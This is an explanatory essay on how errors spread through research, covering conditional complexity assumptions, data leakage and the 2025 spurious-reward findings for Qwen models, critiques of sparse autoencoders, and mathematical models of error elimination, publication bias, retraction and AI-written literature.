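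### Why a stated assumption is easier to trace

The statement of a conditional result includes the hypothesis it depends on. Anyone who uses the ETH bound for Clique to prove another result must normally repeat the condition "if ETH is true", and so must anyone who builds on that result. Searching for the hypothesis by name can therefore find indirect dependents as well as direct ones. In the six-point graph, by contrast, a search for the faulty test could miss the treatment guideline.

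Nobody has to recheck the proofs of conditional results either. "If ETH is true, Clique needs exponential time" is still a correct theorem even though ETH is false, so ETH's failure introduces no error into a paper that claims only this. Researchers still have to determine whether the conclusion has other support, is now known to be false, or is open again. That can be difficult mathematics, as it is for orthogonal vectors, but finding the affected results takes comparatively little work.

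Labels also help when an assumption turns out to be true. Many theorems about prime numbers assume something about the zeros of the zeta function and related functions. Leech and colleagues note that the new theorem in OpenAI's release makes many such results unconditional. Mathematicians can find these results the same way, by looking for the assumption.

OpenAI could trace the sign error quickly because few results were known to depend on it, and those were recent and in the same repository. If the faulty construction had circulated for ten years, someone would have had to read the later papers to find out which had used it, and some of those papers might have relied on it only through other papers.

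The assumptions behind a result can go unmentioned when it is reported outside the specialist literature. In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi criticised news coverage that said improvement on edit distance was impossible without mentioning that this depended on SETH being true. A search for papers that assume SETH would not find a researcher who gave up looking for a faster algorithm because of such a claim.

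Authors can also say when they rely on an unconfirmed result. The Hilbert manuscript's conclusion could read "if these two theorems hold, no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions". Readers would then know what to reconsider if either theorem failed. This practice would have helped researchers who later used the Weil construction, since they could have listed the whole construction as an assumption. It would not have helped anyone find the wrong sign, because the sign was treated as settled in the proof.

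## Machine learning results built on a contaminated test and an untested method

Most machine learning results depend on the assumption, seldom stated, that the model had no access to the test's answers while it was learning. If it did, its score exaggerates how well it will do on new cases. Researchers call this *data leakage*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found it in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. The running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, covers 648 papers in 30 fields.

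Many of those papers did not keep the training data separate from the test data. Other cases are harder to spot. Four papers claimed that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data contained information about the test cases. Two others inherited this kind of problem by reusing a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth used variables that partly revealed the outcome. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

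Leakage can also go undetected while many other papers cite the result. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in 2023.

Language models make the problem worse because they are trained on web text, which can include published test questions and their solutions. In 2025, such contamination helped produce a series of surprising results about mathematical reasoning.

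### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

The results concerned *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a common way to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes several answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise.

A popular algorithm called GRPO then compares each reward with the average for the group. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences and adjusts the model to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. Over many problems, this should make correct reasoning more common.

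In spring 2025, several papers reported large gains from training models with little or no information about which answers were correct. One used a single training problem. Another rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often, without an answer key. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

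In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how bad the rewards could get before the gains disappeared. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Answers that earned a reward | Score after training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 |
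| The model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 63.2% | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The model cannot have learned any mathematics from them, because they contain no information about it.

The same rewards mostly failed on models from other families. OLMo2 models improved significantly only when the rewards were correct, and random or wrong rewards generally left Llama models no better or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also retested the single-problem method and the method that rewards the most common answer. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often did not improve the others. The earlier papers' results therefore held for Qwen but did not support a general claim about language models.

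Shao and colleagues named ten papers whose conclusions came mainly from experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Relying on the same model gave the papers a shared weakness, whether or not they built on one another. The ego depletion experiments similarly looked independent but were all subject to the same publication bias.

### How training without information changed the model

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when it wrote Python code, but did not always do so. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% of the time without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

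Much of this benefit required no training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence reduced a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Random rewards can strengthen an existing habit because of *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from changing a word's probability too much. The limits are typically 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often. Once the probability falls below the lower limit, clipping blocks further downward pushes but still allows upward ones. Once it rises above the upper limit, clipping blocks further upward pushes but still allows downward ones.

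For a word with a probability of 0.5, clipping limits the new probability to between 0.4 and 0.6, and its upward and downward effects roughly cancel. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never blocks an upward push, and the word tends to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

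Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, while an older, standard algorithm did not.

### Test questions the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed instead that Qwen had memorised much of the test. They gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. One of the 40% prompts stopped after "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". A Qwen model completed it word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. A Llama model produced a different problem.

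| Result when shown 60% of each problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completed the problem exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Newer test: completed the problem exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Newer test: gave the correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The newer test was a May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen models. Qwen could no longer complete partial questions on this test, so its MATH-500 result is hard to explain as skill at guessing how maths questions usually end. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same pattern in a model from the next generation, Qwen3.

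Wu and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the gains from bad rewards by writing a program that generates random arithmetic problems. On problems with five or ten steps, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

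Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the strange gains. The memorisation is well established, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the gains, because it changed more than the model's familiarity with the problems. A habit like writing code has less room to help with long calculations, and the experiment rewarded answers on a sliding scale instead of with 0 or 1.

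Other researchers emphasised the model's existing abilities. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposed that the surprising findings depend on whether a model is already good at the type of task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and attributed the effect of random rewards mainly to clipping, which changes how varied the model's answers are. These explanations are compatible, because a memorised answer is probably one the model was already likely to give, and clipping strengthens such answers.

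### Baselines that were too low

A gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers gave the untrained models much lower scores than Qwen's official releases or standardised tests did. In several cases, the untrained model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained model.

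*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whereas Shao and colleagues used a baseline of 49.4%. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The format reward's gain of 13.8 points becomes a loss of 1.1.

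This subtraction is only a rough guide, because a better test setup might also have raised the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues could not check this because, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. But other evidence suggests that much of the gain came from fixing a poor setup. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by about 19 points compared with Qwen's default prompt. That is nearly as large as the gain from training with random rewards.

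In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They had originally suggested that such training brought out useful reasoning the model had already learned.

### What held up

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does improve some models. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had trained this way. These versions scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with a baseline of 64.3%. Qwen's own version, trained to follow instructions, scored 82.9%. The scores may overstate the model's ability because it had memorised many of these problems, but correct rewards also improved its results on the random arithmetic.

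Claims about small improvements held up less well when retested. Many papers used AIME 2024, a test with only 30 problems, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The developers of Open-RS3 reported a score of 46.7%, but the model averaged 30.9% when Tu and colleagues retested it. Its base model scored 28.7% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. DeepScaleR, built from the same base model, held up much better. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 test and 30.3% on the 2025 test, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the base model.

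The idea that models can learn from wrong answers has also lost support. Some papers had reported that a model trained on entirely incorrect answers did about as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the supposedly incorrect answers included correct ones. A model trained after they removed these did 8–10% worse than one trained on correct data.

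A few mistakes in the answer key are less serious. In most of the settings in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), performance stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the answers wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, based on the quantity

*J* = (share of correct answers rewarded) − (share of wrong answers rewarded).

If a checker rewards 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7, and the model still learns, but more slowly. If *J* is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Random rewards treat correct and wrong answers alike, so *J* is 0 and the theory predicts no systematic improvement. This prediction matches the arithmetic results and implies that Qwen's gains on MATH-500 must have come from something other than the information in the rewards.

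These problems came to light quickly. The single-problem paper appeared in April 2025, and by July other teams had retested its method on different models, found the memorised questions and challenged the baselines, whereas the Aβ*56 case took 16 years. A laboratory that could not find Aβ*56 had to wonder whether it had mishandled the tissue, but anyone could download the same Qwen model and run the same test. Researchers still had to infer contamination from the model's behaviour because they did not have Qwen's full training data.

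### How a sparse autoencoder works

The maths papers also had an answer key, so a retest could establish a model's correct score. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, often has nothing comparable. If a method appears to reveal what a model represents internally, researchers usually have no independent record to check the result against.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are an example. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A single number may vary with many unrelated things, so examining the numbers one by one explains little. An SAE is meant to describe each list as a combination of a few *features*, chosen from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language or a particular city.

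*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applied the method to a model of brain recordings, describes a common version. For a list of activations *x*, the SAE calculates

*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*.

The matrix *W*₁ gives every feature a strength. TopK keeps the *k* strongest and sets the rest to zero. *W*₂ turns the remaining features back into a list of activations, *x̂*, and *b* is a fixed offset. With 4,000 activations, for example, an SAE might have 64,000 features and use only 50 at a time. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* to minimize the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

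A low error means that the features preserve most of the information in the activations, but people may still be unable to understand them, and the model may not use them in its own calculations. Researchers usually judge a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. To do this for thousands of features, they have a language model write a description of each one, then test how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

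*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) helped make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular. Researchers then built larger SAEs, new designs and public collections of features. At one point, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind listed its two main goals as studying the basic science of SAEs and scaling them to larger models.

### Readable features in untrained networks

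In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to networks whose weights were random numbers. These networks had learned nothing about language, but their features received interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

Even a network with random weights produces different activations for different words, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find a feature that responds to the word "river". A description of that feature will predict its activity well and so score highly, but the structure it describes comes from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but a high score is poor evidence that they are. Papers that used such scores as evidence of a model's learned concepts therefore need other support.

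This comparison requires no answer key, so researchers could make it early. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried a version of it on a small single-layer network in October 2023. The systematic comparison using automated scores came only in January 2025.

### Tests on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could help with a practical task that has a measurable outcome. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. They compared SAEs with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of a model's activations and learn the weights from labelled examples. The probes worked better and used less compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

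In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on many classification tasks under difficult conditions, where SAEs seemed most likely to help. Averaged across datasets, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. The team also found that simpler methods did about as well as SAEs at detecting mislabelled data and misleading correlations, tasks where SAEs had at first seemed good.

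In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they wanted SAEs to beat other methods and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. The reinforcement learning papers had made a similar mistake by comparing their methods with an untrained model that they had tested badly. *Takeaways* also warns that lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE more useful, though much of the work on new designs aimed to reduce that error.

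### The case for SAEs and where they stand

Kantamneni and colleagues cite some practical successes with SAEs. In these studies, SAEs helped to remove bias from a classifier, identified undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and were more effective than other methods at stopping a model from producing a certain kind of code. Each study examined one example, and some used stronger comparisons than others. But the results that measured a change in behaviour do not depend on interpretability scores, so the comparison with random networks does not undermine them.

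A better argument for SAEs is that they need no labels, so they might reveal concepts nobody has thought of. A probe can detect harmful intent, for example, only after someone has defined it and collected examples. The classification tests do not rule out this advantage of SAEs, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for in each test. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks.

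It is hard to know whether such a discovery is real. One way to check is to create artificial data with known features and see whether an SAE recovers them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs found only 9% of the true features in such a test. Real language models may organise information differently from the artificial data, so the figure may not apply to them directly. Still, the result gives little reason to trust SAEs on real models, where the true features are unknown.

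As of late 2026, SAEs remain a reasonable way to generate ideas about what a model is doing, but the evidence does not justify treating their features as a reliable account of its reasoning. For example, a researcher who finds a feature that seems to represent deception could strengthen or suppress it to test whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. It would be much harder to show that the model has no other way of representing deception, which someone relying on the feature as a safety check would need to know.

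## Mathematical models of errors that spread through a body of knowledge

Case studies can show how far an error spread, but not how much checking would have stopped it. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues studied this question using a simple model of research called the *cumulative knowledge process*. They proved that if checks are frequent enough and go back far enough through earlier results, every error is eventually removed, along with every result that depends on it. If checks are too rare or too shallow, new results may keep building on an error forever.

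### How the process works

The process starts with one correct result and adds one new result at a time. Each new result builds on exactly one earlier result, so the dependency graph is a tree. Every addition has three steps:

1. The new result picks an earlier one to build on. The chance of picking a particular result is proportional to its weight, which is one plus the number of unmarked results that already build on it directly. Popular results therefore tend to become more popular.
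2. With probability ε (epsilon), the new result contains a primary error.
3. With checking probability *p*, someone checks the new result and works back through the *k* results before it in the chain. If they come to a primary error, or to a result that someone has already marked as false, they stop and mark everything from there to the new result. Nothing can build on a marked result.

A check exposes a secondary error only by going back as far as a primary error or a marked result.

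Here is an invented example with *k* = 2, in which the numbers give the order of the results:

```
1 ──> 2 ──> 3 ──> 4 ──> 5
                  │
                  └───> 6
```

Result 3 contains a primary error. Results 4 and 5 then build on it without a check. At that point results 1 to 4 each have a weight of 2 and result 5 has a weight of 1, so result 6 has a 2/9 chance of building on result 4. It does, and someone who checks result 6 looks at results 6, 4 and 3, finds the error and marks all three.

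Result 5 depends on the same error, but it was not on the path, so nobody marks it. Result 1 still has a weight of 2, and results 2 and 5 now have a weight of 1 each, so the next result has a 1/4 chance of building on result 5. Suppose result 7 does so and someone checks it. They look at results 7, 5 and 4, see that result 4 is marked, and mark the other two, which eliminates the error.

If nobody checks result 7, result 8 may build on it. Someone who checks result 8 will look only at results 8, 7 and 5 and find nothing wrong, because the error is in result 4, one step further back.

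### Thresholds for survival and elimination

*Elimination* means that for every primary error, there comes a time when people have marked the error and all its dependents. *Survival* means that there is some chance, possibly small, that a primary error or something that depends on it will always remain unmarked.

The clearest thresholds are for a simplified process that starts with one primary error and adds no others:

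| Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *p* at least 6/7 and *k* at least 5 | Elimination |
| *p* at most 1/4, however deep the checks | Survival |
| *k* = 2, for any *p* below 1 | Survival |

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues left open what happens when *p* is between 1/4 and 6/7, and whether checks of three or four steps can ever be enough.

When new errors keep arriving, the condition for elimination also depends on ε. If 10% of new results contain a primary error, checking 90% of results to a depth of five is enough. The expected number of undetected false results is then at most

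ε(1 − *p*) / (1 − ε) = 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1%

of the expected number of sound ones. Most of these are new mistakes that have not yet gained many dependents.

Deep checks can limit how far an error spreads even when it survives. In the simplified process, if *p* is at least 12/(2*k* − 3), no connected group of undetected false results is likely to grow much faster than the 0.55th power of the total number of results. This bound has little practical value when checks are rare. With *p* = 0.1, the checks would have to go back 62 steps, and the constants in the proof are so large that the bound exceeds the total number of results until there are about 10²⁶ of them.

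### Where the thresholds come from

Marking breaks the undetected false results into fragments. The head of each fragment is a result that builds directly on a marked one, as result 5 did. The proof of elimination gives every result in a fragment a score equal to its weight, doubled for each step between it and the head. Let *S* be the fragment's total score and *D* its total weight.

A check that gets past the head to the marked result removes the head. Everything left in the fragment is then at least one step closer to a marked result, so the total score falls by at least half. In a large fragment, the chance that a new result attaches close enough to the head for this to happen is at least (2*k* − 3)/*D*. Checking therefore lowers the score by an average of at least

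*p* × (2*k* − 3)/*D* × *S*/2.

New results that escape such a check raise the score by at most 3*S*/*D* on average. Checking outweighs this increase if *p*(2*k* − 3) is at least 6. For *k* = 5 this gives *p* ≥ 6/7, while for *k* = 4 it would require a probability above 1. Checking more than five steps deep makes large fragments easier to eliminate but does not help with small ones, where every check already gets past the head. For small fragments, the same argument also requires *p* ≥ 6/7. These values are sufficient for the proof, but the true threshold may well be lower.

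Two-step checks fail for a different reason. They can remove a fragment's head only when a new result builds directly on it. A head with one dependent keeps a weight of 2 while the fragment below it grows, so new results become less and less likely to build on it. The fragment can grow so large before its head is removed that its expected size at that point is infinite. Removing the head can then leave many smaller fragments, each of which may grow in the same way.

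### Several parents, other habits and bad actors

*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) allows for dishonest contributors and for new results with several parents, since real results usually build on more than one earlier result. In this version of the model, parents can be chosen by popularity, at random or by many rules in between. At some steps a bad actor adds the new result instead, chooses its parents up to a fixed number, decides whether it contains an error, and skips the check.

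Frequent and deep checks still eliminate errors if bad actors are rare enough. Suppose the parents of new results are chosen by popularity, 10% of new results contain primary errors, and 95% come with checks at least four steps deep. If bad actors can use up to three parents, the condition in the proof allows them to contribute about 5% of all results. However, checks cannot eliminate errors if popularity matters too much. When a result's appeal grows as fast as the cube of its number of dependents, errors can survive any amount of checking short of certainty.

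Extra parents can make errors easier to find because each one gives a check another path back to earlier results. When every result has at least three parents, frequent checks that go back two steps can eliminate a single error. In this version, however, a checker also notices whether the last result they reach has a marked parent, which amounts to looking one step further, so the contrast with the tree is smaller than it looks.

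Brandenberger and colleagues also proved that when *p* is less than ε, errors can survive however deep the checks go. The proof counts the starting points of undetected error, which are unmarked primary errors and sound arguments that build directly on marked results. A new result adds a starting point if it contains a primary error and nobody checks it, which has probability ε(1 − *p*). If it has no primary error and someone checks it, the check stops at the first starting point it reaches, so it removes at most one. That has probability at most (1 − ε)*p*. The average change among an error's dependents is therefore at least

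ε(1 − *p*) − (1 − ε)*p* = ε − *p*.

If this quantity is positive, new mistakes create starting points faster than checks remove them. Checking more deeply doesn't help, because even a very deep check removes only one starting point. If people check each parent separately, they have more chances to find an error, and the condition becomes that *p* times the average number of parents is less than ε.

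Keeping *p* above ε is not enough to guarantee that errors are eliminated. A more detailed theorem in the same paper shows that errors can survive for any *p* up to 0.28 when each result has one parent, parents are chosen by popularity and the error rate is 10%. Proving that extra checking never makes things worse is surprisingly hard, and Brandenberger and colleagues proved it only for the simplified process with one parent per result.

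A check that sometimes misses a primary error has the same effect as a less frequent check, so the elimination results still hold with *p* multiplied by the detection rate. In the BMJ trial, reviewers found about a third of the planted errors, so checks of that quality would give an effective *p* of about 0.33 even if everyone did them. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test still had a detection rate below 6/7, or about 86%, though all eleven together exceeded it. These rates come from reading single manuscripts, and finding an error several papers back is probably harder.

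Ben-Eliezer and colleagues thank four readers for finding mistakes in earlier versions of their paper. One of them, Anna Brandenberger, later co-wrote the generalisation.

### How well the assumptions fit research

In both versions, a result counts as false if anything it builds on is false. Conclusion E in the six-point graph would count as false if the laboratory test failed, even though the genetic study would still support it. The process therefore exaggerates how far errors spread unless the graph includes only essential dependencies.

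In this process, a check that finds an error is also always right, and its marks are permanent. Real checks are less conclusive, as the failed searches for Aβ*56 showed. Permanent marks rule out repairs, such as Voevodsky's weaker lemma, so the process is too pessimistic about mathematics in this respect.

The assumption that primary errors occur independently is too optimistic. Publication bias affected hundreds of ego depletion experiments at once, and many reinforcement learning papers relied on the same contaminated model. A graph could represent a shared flaw as one faulty result that all the others build on, but only if someone had recognised the connection. Checks can also fail together, but the adjustment for imperfect checks works only if a later check has an independent chance of catching what an earlier one missed. Several groups studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars without noticing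 the faulty lemma.

Time in this process is measured in results, not years. If an error disappears after 1,000 further results, that takes ten years in a field that produces 100 a year and about five weeks in one that produces 10,000. Faster research would shorten the delay only if checking kept pace so that *p* did not fall, and it would not reduce the number of results that come to depend on the error. The theorems on elimination also set no limit on how many results elimination might take.

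Results in the process never go out of date, so every unmarked result keeps some chance that a later one will build on it and that it will be included in a check. Real papers, however, fall out of use. A treatment guideline that no later paper builds on might never be checked in this way, even while doctors continue to follow it.

The most realistic assumption may be that finding an error does not automatically expose everything that depends on it. Brandenberger and colleagues point out that someone who finds a mistake may tell its author and a few others, but rarely has the time or means to contact everyone who relied on it.

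### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Researchers often check a claim by reading other studies of it, which can mislead them if negative results go unpublished. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a field that keeps testing one claim until its members are confident enough to accept or reject it. Readers update their beliefs correctly after every published result but do not know that some results are missing.

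Suppose a test wrongly supports a false claim 5% of the time and misses a true one 40% of the time. A positive result is then 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds in the claim's favour by 12. A negative result multiplies them by 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42.

Now suppose that the claim is false and researchers test it 200 times. They can expect about 10 positive results and 190 negative ones. If they publish all of the positive results and 10% of the negative ones, readers see 10 positive and 19 negative. The odds change by a factor of

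12¹⁰ × 0.42¹⁹ ≈ 4,500

in favour of the false claim (using the unrounded value of 0.42), although most of the published results are negative. If researchers published 20% of the negative results, readers would see 38 of them, and the odds would move against the claim by a factor of about 3,000. For these error rates, Nissen and colleagues found that a field with strict standards of evidence will probably accept a false claim unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to appear as positive ones.

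Actual publication rates for negative results can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with US regulators. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but they published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative and another 5 as positive.

Demanding more evidence does not necessarily help. If published results push belief in the wrong direction on average, waiting for more of them makes a false conclusion more certain. When false positives are common (25%) and researchers publish fewer than about 30% of negative results, stricter standards of evidence make a field more likely to accept false claims. It helps much more if negative results become more surprising, and therefore easier to publish, as a claim gains acceptance. This may have happened in evolutionary biology, where early papers all linked bodily symmetry to mating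 success and later ones increasingly found no link.

The model fits modest claims that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. Nissen and colleagues warn against applying it to conclusions with much broader support, such as the link between smoking and cancer. Researchers may also lose interest in a false claim before accepting it, and readers who know about publication bias can discount positive results, as Carter and McCullough did.

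### How news of a retraction spreads

When an error is exposed, some of the people who believed it may not find out. In *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor simulated how news of a retraction passes between people. Each person either has not heard a false finding, believes it, or knows that it is false. Pairs of people meet at random. A believer always passes the finding to someone who has not heard it, but someone who knows about the retraction mentions it only to believers, because it would mean little to anyone else.

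If people never stop sharing what they know, and everyone is connected at least indirectly, the false belief eventually dies out, though it can spread widely first. On average, the share of people who believed it peaked at about 40% in groups of 10 and 90% in groups of 1,000. But if people share news only for a limited time, some believers may never hear about the retraction because everyone who could have told them has stopped talking about it. These people keep the false belief, even though they would have abandoned it as soon as they heard about the retraction.

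As a result, a later retraction can work better than an early one. When few people believe the finding, those who know about the retraction may find nobody to tell before they lose interest. Once most people believe it, almost every conversation is a chance to correct someone. This doesn't justify delaying a retraction, because more people would believe the finding in the meantime and might build on it. Retractions also worked better when they came from the original source of the finding, because the correction could spread through the same connections as the finding had.

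Citation data give some support to the model's implication that well-known findings should be easier to retract. Memon and colleagues found larger citation losses for highly cited papers. They also found that each additional citation before a retraction was associated with about 0.2 more online mentions, such as news stories and social media posts, in the year around it. However, journalists are more likely to report on a famous paper's retraction, which would produce the same increase in mentions even if researchers never told one another about it.

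The simulation leaves out databases and journals that can reach everyone. LaCroix and colleagues suggest that a search engine which always showed retractions beside the papers would act like a person who never stops sharing news of them. In the model, such a source, if connected to everyone, would eventually correct every false belief.

### Readers who rely on AI summaries

Readers also have to decide which papers to check, and AI makes papers easier to write. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, spend effort verifying it, or trust it without checking. They know each author's reputation, defined as the probability that the author's papers are correct.

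Suppose that using a correct result is worth 1, using a wrong one is worth −2, and checking a paper takes effort worth 0.2. Readers do best to ignore authors with a reputation below 0.2, trust those above 0.9 and check the rest. As the number of papers grows, readers have less attention for each, which effectively raises the 0.2 deducted for checking. The range of reputations they check then narrows from both ends towards 2/3, and they trust authors above the range and ignore those below it. They still check the same number of papers, but the share of all papers that they check falls towards zero. This result reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking papers faster than the effort of writing them.

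Reputation affects how closely people examine a paper. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only its Nobel laureate co-author, and 65% did when it named only a junior co-author.

Readers might instead ask an AI to summarise what the literature says. In the model, the summary reports the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. Careful papers are right with probability *q*, independently of one another. AI-written papers make up a share *s* of the literature and all repeat the same AI's answer. When that answer is wrong, the only correct papers are the careful ones that got it right, which are (1 − *s*)*q* of the total. They form a majority only if

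*s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*).

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the threshold is 37.5%. The summary of a large literature is almost certain to be correct below that threshold, but above it the summary is correct only when the AI is. When the AI is wrong, everyone who reads the summary makes the same mistake.

AI reviewers could lower the threshold. If an AI reviewer accepts every paper that agrees with its answer but only a share *r* of those that disagree, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)). With *q* = 0.8, the threshold falls to about 17% when *r* = 0.5, and when *r* is below 0.25, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes even if people write all of the papers. Letting summaries draw on unreviewed preprints would restore the 37.5% threshold, because the rejected papers would be counted again.

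These figures depend on strong assumptions. A good summary would weigh the evidence in each paper instead of counting votes, and a good AI referee would be more likely to accept a dissenting paper if it was right. AI-written papers also may not all make the same mistake. If each repeated the AI's answer only half the time and otherwise did independent work as reliable as a careful paper's, the threshold would double to 75%. Their mistakes are likely to overlap somewhat, though. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

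The assumption that mistakes in careful papers are independent may be just as unrealistic. A 2010 summary of the ego depletion literature would have reported a strong effect even though it included no AI-written papers, because the published experiments shared the same bias.

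## How fast errors would compound under automated research

How far an error spreads depends on how fast research moves relative to checking. If both speed up equally, about as many later results will rely on the error as before, only sooner. If checking falls behind, that number can grow enormously. Two calculations with invented numbers show how much this ratio matters.

### Two illustrative calculations

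Suppose that a field produces 1,000 results a year, that 10% of them contain a primary error, and that people have time to check 300. The checking probability *p* is then 0.3, three times the error rate. Now let AI double the field's output every year while the number of checks stays at 300. After *t* years,

*p* = 0.3 / 2ᵗ,

which falls below 0.1 once 2ᵗ exceeds 3. That takes about 19 months, by which time the field is producing 3,000 results a year. From then on, errors can survive however deep the checks go, as Brandenberger and colleagues proved for their simplified model of research.

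Halving the error rate to 5% through more careful work would delay this by only one year, because output would have to double just once more to reach the new threshold. If the number of checks grew by 50% a year, *p* would stay above 10% for almost four years, and if it doubled along with output, *p* would never fall. But if each check catches only a third of errors, as reviewers did in the BMJ trial, the effective value of *p* is already 10% at the start.

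The second calculation follows a single undetected error. Suppose that the flawed result gains 0.5 dependents a year, and that each dependent gains 0.5 a year in turn. After *d* years, the total number of dependents is about

e^(0.5*d*) − 1.

If research runs four times as fast, 0.5 becomes 2.

| Speed of research | Detection delay | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | 3.5 |
| Four times as fast | 3 years | 400 |
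| Four times as fast | 18 months | 19 |
| Four times as fast | 9 months | 3.5 |

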